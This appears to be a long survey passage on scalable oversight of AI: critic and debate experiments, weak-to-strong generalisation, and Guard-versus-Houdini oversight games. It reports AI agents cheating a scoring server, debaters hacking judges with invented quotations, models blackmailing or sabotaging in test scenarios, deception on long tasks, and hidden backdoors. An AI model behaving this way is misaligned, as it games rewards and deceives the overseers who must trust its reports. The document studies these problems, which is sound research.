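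*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at the AI conference AAAI, looked for signs of this strategy in Bowman's transcripts. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended with a correct answer and 5.6 when they ended with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8 messages. One might expect the opposite if questioning the model exposed its mistakes.

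The pattern isn't conclusive, because people probably ask more about hard questions, which they would get wrong more often anyway. On QuALITY, the number of messages made no difference. People who haven't read the story have few answers of their own to rely on, so the strategy can't explain the gains there, which may reflect real skill in questioning the model.

### Two experiments with a usually reliable model

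Recchia and colleagues then ran experiments with questions that participants would rarely know the answer to. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two options, and participants knew that the AI was usually, but not always, right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, a longer version of the paper, give the full results:

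| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the model | 55% |
| Participants after talking to it, without the two arguments | 69% |
| Participants after talking to it, with the two arguments | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Participants corrected the model on 72 of the 192 questions it had originally got wrong. But their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they ended up with the wrong answer on about 100 of the 576 it had got right. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched its answer and argued for the right one. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Those 40 cases are real oversight, but this kind of oversight depends on the model contradicting itself when it is wrong.

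The two arguments made no significant difference to accuracy overall. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, participants who read the arguments were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong.

The second experiment was meant to give people a better chance. It hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, paid them $17.50 a question and gave them 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, a participant:

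1. stated how likely each option was
2. read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then revised the probabilities
3. searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI
4. gave final probabilities

Half of the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, such as what a particular Lojban word means. This is close to how amplification splits questions, except that here the model chose the smaller ones. The guidance didn't help, as participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it (p = 0.19). In the first of two waves of participants, the guided group did slightly but significantly worse. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting GPT-4's answer every time.

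Web research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though the shift was smaller than for its right answers. In the second wave, a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. The participants' notes suggest how it happened. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

Some of that reasoning is sound. Suppose a careful researcher starts out 75% sure of the AI's answer, and that searching exposes 40% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. After a search that finds no error, the researcher should be about 83% sure. But confidence in the exposed wrong answers would fall to zero, so average confidence across all the wrong answers would fall from 75% to 50%. In the experiment, that average rose. The participants seem to have counted any support for part of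 the AI's reasoning as support for its conclusion, which is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. However, GPT-4 got only 12 of the questions wrong, so web searches may also have happened to be misleading on those 12.

Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's research questions on those 12 problems would guide a non-expert towards the right answer. Ten further people did the task without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered anyone's score, but the result makes that worth testing.

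Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on two-option questions with people who weren't experts, and they write that their results provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. Expert judges, better guidance or a debate over several rounds could produce better results. The researchers recommend that future studies compare any method with just letting people read the model's preferred answer. They had not seen any published method beat that baseline with human judges and a leading model.

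Their results do fit a wider pattern. They cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. There were losses when the task was making decisions and gains when it was creating content. In *CoworkerBench*, professionals doing office work met 39.6% of the checks on their own and about 20 percentage points more with an AI assistant. Evaluating an agent's work is a decision, so evidence that AI helps people produce work is a poor guide to whether it helps them judge it.

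### Use by AI companies

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) state in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. A single counterexample would refute this claim, so OpenAI's own publications are enough to test it.

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it wrote that it was beginning to integrate similar models into its RLHF labelling. This is evidence that OpenAI intended to use critics, but not that raters went on to use them routinely or that the resulting labels trained a released model.

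A stronger counterexample came in late 2025. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), one of CriticGPT's developers said that an AI reviewer now checks every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. Trębacz presented this as scalable oversight in practice. The reviewer works better when it can see the whole codebase rather than only the changed lines, which matches the experience with agents' hidden mistakes.

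This refutes the claim only if "protocol" includes any AI critique that helps people check AI work, in which case the claim was already out of date when Bodkin and colleagues made it. It doesn't refute the narrower claim about procedures such as amplification, recursive reward modelling or debate. Code review also protects a codebase rather than supplying the judgements that train a model. The narrower claim is more relevant to RLHF itself.

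Positive reactions don't show that developers are catching more bugs, either. Trębacz warned that developers may rely on the reviewer too much, and that models could learn to game its checks. The reviewer and the model that writes the code are both part of Codex, OpenAI's coding system, so they may well share blind spots.

There are signs that people are already checking less of the work themselves. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick out pieces of a laboratory's research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help, as in a thesis defence. If nobody could explain a piece, work on it would stop until someone understood it.

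## Debate between AI systems before a judge

An AI critic that reviews an agent's work can raise false alarms, and debate adds a second AI system to answer them. The two systems argue over the same question, each trying to expose the other's mistakes, and a judge who may know far less than either decides which to believe. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train models on tasks that people can't judge directly.

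### The game and its central bet

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

One model can argue both sides during training and then answer questions without a debate. A reward model can learn to predict people's verdicts, as in ordinary RLHF, so a person doesn't have to judge every training debate.

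Suppose two debaters disagree about the hospital's waiting times. One says patients wait 31 days on average. The other says at least 41, because the calculation left out 2,000 people. The first replies that those records were incomplete. The second then shows one of them, a referral from three months ago with no appointment date. The manager would never have read step 40 of the log, but can easily see that this patient is still waiting.

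Debate rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep the whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw anywhere in it. If the assumption is right, honesty is the best strategy, and training should lead both debaters to it. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether the assumption holds for a given kind of question.

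"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, but only 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to one wrong digit at the start. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, but most real arguments have no such guarantee.

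### What the complexity result says

Computer scientists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. NP contains the problems whose solutions can be checked in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. These include finding perfect play in board games with a limited number of moves.

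A judge who can do only quick checks can decide problems in NP by hearing from one model. Irving and colleagues prove that the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by listening to a debate, provided both debaters play perfectly.

Debaters can narrow a large disagreement to one small enough for the judge to check. Suppose one debater claims that a hospital's 12,000 patients have waited 372,000 days in total, an average of 31, and the other denies it. The first debater must give a total for each half of the list, and the two must add up to 372,000. If that figure is wrong, at least one of the two totals is wrong too, and the opponent chooses which to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed half. After at most 14 rounds they disagree about a single patient, whose record the judge can look up. A list twice as long would take only one more round. *Debate is efficient with your time*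 (2026) shows that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of places the judge has to inspect need grow only logarithmically with the problem's size.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, a judge who never gets a small check wrong, and a question that breaks down into such checks. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy, not a forecast of what trained models will do. Their protocol could also require an honest debater to simulate an astronomically long computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a feasible number of steps, even against an opponent who can use exponentially many.

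### Arguments that hide their own mistake

In 2020 Barnes described a way for the dishonest side to win anyway, which researchers call the *obfuscated arguments* problem. Suppose a debater offers a 100-step argument with one wrong step that neither side can identify. The honest opponent may know the conclusion is false but still has to attack a particular step, and a random choice would find the mistake one time in a hundred. To the judge, this argument looks like a sound one of the same length.

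Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover–estimator debate* in 2025 as an answer. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe how it proceeds:

1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks the claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and splits that one next.
4. This continues until a claim is simple enough to check.

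The estimator can assign the conclusion a low probability without finding the mistake. If it gives each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right and treats the steps as independent, it gives the conclusion a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰).

According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the protocol guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, if the argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the main one. The chain of 100 steps is unstable, because raising the probability of each step from 99% to 100% raises the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 100%. The protocol therefore stops unstable arguments from winning partly by excluding them from the guarantee, which means the guarantee also doesn't cover a true claim whose only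 proof is a long chain.

Guan and Hou tried to train models on this game, using questions about long passages. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn. They may be right, but their models had only a billion parameters and may have been too weak to play the game.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

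Nearly all experiments use *free-form* debate, in which the debaters write ordinary prose and don't have to narrow their disagreement to one checkable point. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

Most early tests used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't make human judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result. Its debaters were skilled people who had read the story. The judges couldn't read it at all, but they could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate.

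Michael's team compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a judge questions a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors under consultancy arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have had a strong incentive to point out. Michael's team also warned that mistakes by the dishonest debaters may explain some of the accuracy under debate.

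Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in 2024. Software marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. Quanta Magazine reports that AI judges got 76% of answers right when the debaters had been optimised to persuade, and 54% without debate, which is barely better than chance. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was. This is some of the best evidence for the central bet. But a debater can often settle a question about a story the judge cannot see by quoting the right sentence, so the gain may come from finding evidence rather than from testing arguments.

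Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also gave weak AI judges questions in mathematics, logic and science. The debaters reasoned better than the judges but had no text that the judges couldn't see. According to *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems*, debate was slightly better than consultancy on these questions, but only one of the four judges did better with debate than alone. More persuasive debaters no longer made the judges more accurate.

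### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, where many people hold strong views. They report that human judges' accuracy on the COVID-19 claims rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after they talked to one adviser.

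*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three statements of up to 100 words. Participants chose the correct one of two claims 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

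The improvement is real, but it overstates how much the debate helped. People who start below 50% on a two-way choice would improve even if the debate only made them guess again, and the adviser's group could not gain this way. Judging from the published percentages, one group had only about 90 people and the other about 80, so the nine-point gap in final accuracy could also be chance. Combining judges looked more promising. Votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3% correct, though letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves added nothing.

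Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. When the researchers didn't plant a belief in the judges first, debate raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the score of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Style can also influence a verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

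The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure reflects the effect of selected rhetoric rather than that of an average debater. In training, both sides could learn the same tricks, which might then cancel out, though the judge would also have more noise to read through.

### Better than one adviser, or better than no help

Consultancy is easier to beat when the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time, because such an adviser can leave the judge worse off than having no adviser at all. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made the comparison fairer by having the adviser write and defend its own answer. In the debates, a critic read that answer and chose whether to agree, and a weaker judge then marked the answer right or wrong.

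The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The team added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

| Task | Debater and judge | Full debate | Critic's first message only | One adviser | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 90.6 | 89.6 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
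| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 61.5 | 62.1 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B, 35B | 69.0 | 70.9 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
| Maths | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 74.6 | 72.7 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 57.5 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B, 35B | 83.3 | 84.6 | 69.2 | 66.1 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 79.1 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 73.9 | 75.2 | 74.1 | 72.9 |

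Debate clearly beat the single adviser in five of the eight rows. But for gpt-oss on maths, debate scored six points higher than the adviser and no higher than showing the judge only the answer. The adviser had persuaded the judge to accept wrong answers, and debate only reversed that loss. A developer could get the same result with fewer resources by hiding the explanation.

The adviser resembles ordinary RLHF when a rater reads a model's defence of its own work, so a gain for debate over the adviser shows that an opponent protects the judge from persuasion. A gain over the bare answer shows that the judge learns something new from the debate. This is the harder test, and debate beat the bare answer by 15 to 19 points in three rows and about 5 in a fourth.

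Where debate helped, nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message. Rebuttals changed those scores by less than two points. The critic helped mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers, which is the more useful correction for training. The size of the gain depends on how the instructions are worded. With a simpler judge prompt, debate's lead over the adviser on code fell from 14 points to 7 for the larger Qwen pair.

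Elasky and colleagues describe a capability threshold that the judge has to pass for debate to help. The threshold doesn't seem to be the ability to solve the task, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself and gained a great deal from debate, while gpt-oss 20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing. In their main paper, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. When gpt-oss 20B reached a correct verdict on code, it had verified the answer itself in 82% of cases with one adviser but only 31% with a debate. Otherwise it mostly summarised the arguments.

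The paper tested five pairs of models, and both conditions failed together in the two that didn't benefit, so the threshold is still a hypothesis, though other results fit it. Elasky and Nakasako had earlier found that debate with smaller models was no better than an adviser. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judge did 6.3% better when the two advisers worked through their disagreement together, while stronger judges did about 3% better with debate.

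Even the judges that benefited relied heavily on the critic. On one measure, the larger Qwen judge scored 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Critics fail on harder questions, which explains some of that gap, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. Julian Michael, the first author of the 2023 study, objected in a comment that the set-up was "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Because no critic in these experiments had to defend a lie, the results barely test the bet that Irving's group made, though they are good evidence for asking a second model to check an answer.

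### Training on the verdicts

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on the results of an adversarial version of debate. The model learned both to solve maths problems and to attack solutions. A weaker, frozen Gemini judge voted eight times on each solution, and each role's reward was its share of the votes. Six votes for the solver gave it a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

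Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by writing passages that imitated the judge or a critic. It did this in almost every solution by 60% of the way through training. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy.

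The two extra points matter less than the stability, since early stopping is unreliable without an answer key.

In early runs, the critic also fooled the judge. It wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such limits, but they admit that a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle mistake. The reward also overrode the critic's instructions. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did.

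Rebuttals helped here when the judge was weak. When the judge couldn't reason before answering, the critic often invented quotations, and verdicts were more accurate if the solver could reply. Elasky's team found no such benefit, but its critics were free to agree and weren't trained to win.

Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier maths problems, in which the solver also became more accurate, but reward hacking got worse as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Debate training can evidently reduce reward hacking or worsen it, depending on how well the researchers balance the game.

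Debate will also have to work with a wider gap in ability between judge and debaters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimated how often weaker systems could successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. At the skill gap the paper reports, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and 13.5% in the next best game, and the rates fell as the overseen systems got stronger.

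### What a debate over an agent's work would need

No judge in these experiments decided a debate about a long agent trajectory. Kenton and colleagues say debate could be useful for coding agents' trajectories, but they tested only maths. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agent safety, calls it premature to rank debate against other oversight methods for working agents.

Irving and colleagues suggested one debate for each action an agent takes. The hospital's question would then require 120 debates in every training attempt. A single debate over the finished attempt would take much less work, and the earlier experiments suggest what such a debate would require.

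Both debaters would need the whole log and the original files, because a critic who saw only the final report would be as easy to mislead as the manager. The judge doesn't need to read the log, but must be able to trust what the debaters show from it. Software should therefore check every quotation against the log, as it checked quotations from the story in Khan's experiment. Otherwise a critic could quote a command that the agent never ran, as Kenton's critics invented quotations.

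The debaters would also have to argue about a narrow claim, because a debate over whether the report is misleading could go on indefinitely. Checking the claim that step 40 removed patients who are still waiting would require one command, one deleted row and someone who knows what a missing date means. If the log records the number of rows after each step, the debaters could find the deletion by repeatedly halving the part of the log they search, which would take at most seven rounds for 120 steps.

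Halving works only for mistakes that can be traced to a specific step. If an agent never checked for duplicate patients, the critic has no faulty step to quote but can still point out that the check is missing. The other side must then show the step where the check happened or concede. Debate is much less able to settle whether a 59-step detour was reasonable to try, because both debaters can quote the log accurately and still disagree.

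## Training on tasks people can judge and relying on generalisation

Critiques, smaller questions and debate are meant to help people judge difficult work. Developers can instead give accurate feedback on work that people can already judge, and rely on the model to behave equally well on work they can't. For example, a hospital manager could check an agent's report on 50 referrals by hand. If training on many such reports taught the agent to mention every record it dropped, its report on 12,000 referrals might be reliable even though nobody had read the log.

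This works only if what the model learns carries over, or *generalises*, across one or more of these gaps:

- *Weak to strong*: the supervisor knows less than the model and gets some labels wrong.
- *Easy to hard*: the labels are right, but they cover only the easier problems.
- *Short to long*: the labels are right, but they cover only brief tasks, and the behaviour has to last for hundreds of steps.

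### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the first gap by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. The OpenAI team followed these steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. Fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
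3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it can do with perfect supervision (the ceiling).

The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did no harm.

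On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. This is probably because GPT-4 had already learned a lot about the tasks in pretraining, so the labels mainly had to show it which task to do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains to the student and teacher having learned different things, which could explain how a student with 60% accuracy reaches 75% after training on labels from a teacher with 70%.

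The results were much worse for reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. If the supervisor were 65% accurate and the ceiling were 75%, the student would reach 66%. The team didn't train a policy against these reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how they would perform under optimisation.

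The researchers improved results on language questions by adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward modelling, the best combination of changes reached 30% to 40%, but it used correct labels to decide when to stop training, which a developer without those labels couldn't do.

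### AI agents look for better methods

Later work has had more success with preferences. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled comparisons for training models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the training gave more weight to labels with higher confidence. An automatic judge preferred the trained models to their original versions 56.6% of the time on average, compared with 53.9% for models trained on human labels. The difference is small, and the judge was itself a preference model.

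A much larger gain came from Anthropic in April 2026, when Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). A supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters trained a student with 4 billion to predict people's preferences between chat answers. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

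The agents' best method also worked on new datasets of mathematics and code, but another method failed on code. The team then tried one of the top methods on Anthropic's training data with Claude Sonnet 4. This method estimates how likely the weak supervisor is to be wrong on each example and combines the supervisor's label with the student's own prediction. With the small models, it had recovered 78% of the gap, but at production scale it gained only half a point, which was within the noise.

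The agents also cheated. They could submit answers to a scoring server as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out which label was correct. They also tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks.

Even without cheating, the agents needed someone with the correct answers to score every attempt, which is impossible for work that nobody can judge. Developers would have to find a method on problems with known answers and trust it to work on the others, and the disappointing result with Sonnet 4 suggests that they can't assume it will. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes testing training signals on research problems that people solved after a model's knowledge cutoff, so that answers exist but the model hasn't read them.

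### From easy problems to hard ones

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the MATH benchmark, which sorts competition problems into five levels of difficulty. They gave their models solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, but only the questions at levels 4 and 5.

Leaving out the hard solutions lowered accuracy surprisingly little. A 34-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the easy levels solved 32.2% of the test problems, compared with 35.4% for one fine-tuned on all five levels. The main finding was that a reward model trained to judge the steps of easy solutions could also usefully score attempts at hard problems. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained against those scores solved 34.0% of the test problems, while the same model fine-tuned on solutions from every level solved 31.4%. The test set covers all five levels, so these figures mix easy and hard problems,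 but the reward model helped especially on the hard ones.

This supports training an evaluator on easy tasks and using it to judge harder ones. However, mathematics is a favourable case because the standard for a correct step is the same at every level of difficulty. Agent tasks are less uniform, so a rule that held in every small task a rater checked may fail in a larger one.

### From short tasks to long ones

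There is little direct evidence on the third gap. Researchers have shown that agents perform worse as tasks get longer, but they have rarely tested whether honesty or obedience learned on short tasks carries over to long ones.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured success on tasks with 2 to 32 dependent steps. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the log-odds of success by 0.44. At that rate, an agent that succeeds on 90% of two-step tasks would succeed on about 61% of 32-step tasks. Padding the context with extra text didn't make the decline significantly steeper, and compressing the context made it worse, so the number of steps seems to matter more than the amount of text.

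Instruction-following may be more sensitive to the amount of text. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) cites studies in which models followed instructions less well as their input grew, and in which even trained safety behaviour weakened. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes web agents that stop applying conditions such as "new only" partway through a purchase. Training can also make models less obedient. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that without specific training to follow rules in its system message, the model earned no reward on more than half of the coding agents' tasks because it broke those rules. Its developers included this training in the agent tasks themselves instead of relying on transfer from chat.

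The best evidence on transfer from chat to agents comes from Anthropic. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations without tools, and the models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research when they acted as agents in fictional scenarios. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, blame this mainly on gaps in that training. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios:

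| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Agents resisting similar temptations, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with the agent's ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same with reasons, 85 million tokens | about 1% |

The researchers then trained the model on 3 million tokens of ordinary chat in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. This worked as well as the 85 million tokens of agent scenarios, and the model did better on a broader assessment. So chat training can transfer to agent tasks, and the content of the chats matters a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

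However, the experiment changed the setting from chat to agent without varying the length of the task. Two deception benchmarks come closer to testing the effect of length. In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models a series of 14 linked consulting tasks under an AI supervisor. Some models that had appeared honest on short tests deceived the supervisor, often by building on an earlier misstatement.

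Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, tested nine newer models and counted how often they misrepresented facts they had been given. Each task had a routine version and one that added a temptation, such as a deadline or a lack of checks. These are four of the nine:

| Model | Tool use, routine | Long task, routine | Tool use, tempted | Long task, tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 58.3% | 36.0% | 83.3% |
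| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2.2% | 1.5% | 36.8% | 47.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% | 3.1% | 54.8% | 99.6% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9% | 33.1% | 27.1% | 94.0% |

When the tasks included a temptation, all nine models deceived more often in long tasks than in tool use. In the routine versions, three of the nine deceived slightly less often in the long tasks. These figures are worrying, but they don't isolate the effect of length either, because the long tasks also introduced new facts that contradicted the agent's earlier work. None of these studies ran a clean test, which would train a model only on short tasks and then give it the same kind of task at 5, 50 and 500 steps.

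### The odds of overseeing a stronger system

If one large gap is too wide, developers could try several small ones. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger model, which would then oversee the next. Engels and colleagues estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a "Houdini", which tries to get away with it. Every model gets a rating in each role, as a chess player does, and

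P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a 400-point deficit gives it 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena scores. In most games, more capable models became better Guards faster than they became better Houdinis. The exception was a game about hiding a backdoor in a program, where stronger Houdinis gained mostly because more of their backdoors worked. The working backdoors were no harder to spot.

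When the strongest model was 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability, oversight succeeded 10.0% of the time in the backdoor game and 9.4% in a role-play about an AI escaping from its developer. The success rate in debate was 51.7%, only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

Overseeing a stronger model in several small steps can help. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, and ratings in both roles rise point for point with ability. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 56%, because every extra step is another chance to fail.

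The games leave out most of what matters for training. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were prompted to, and they were not trained on the Guard's verdicts. The calculation also treats each step as independent. It assumes that a model becomes a trustworthy Guard once another model has overseen it successfully, which would require its good behaviour under supervision to generalise to its next job.

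### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A student trained on a supervisor's labels minimises its loss by predicting those labels, errors included. With unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse before it had finished one pass through the data.

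A reasonable reply is that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, and the confidence term reduced copying further. But the OpenAI team doubted that this would carry over to human supervisors. Pretraining had not taught its students to imitate small models, but it trains any language model extensively to predict what people write, so human mistakes may be easier to copy. The confidence term also helps only if the student is usually right when its answer differs from its supervisor's.

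### Behaving well only where someone checks

Even with correct labels, an agent could learn either to report every record it drops or to report dropped records only when somebody might notice. Both habits earn the same reward on tasks that people can judge, so more of the same training can't select between them. Good behaviour can also depend on an irrelevant cue. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

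Teaching a model the reasons for its behaviour may influence which habit it learns. In a small experiment, Anthropic trained two models on documents describing different values, then fine-tuned both on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Each model then applied the values from its documents to unrelated subjects such as art and transport. The success of the advice chats also suggests that reasons matter, but neither result shows how a model behaves when it predicts with high confidence that nobody will check.

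Developers can also thoroughly check a few long tasks chosen at random, so that the agent can't tell which ones will be checked. If an agent hides a problem in 5% of long attempts and a careful evaluator spots 60% of hidden problems, checking 50 attempts would have a 78% chance of revealing at least one. Labelling a trajectory for *OSWorld-Pro* took 16 hours, and at that rate the 50 checks would take 800 hours. If the agent hid a problem in only one attempt in 200, the same 50 checks would have about a 14% chance of revealing one.
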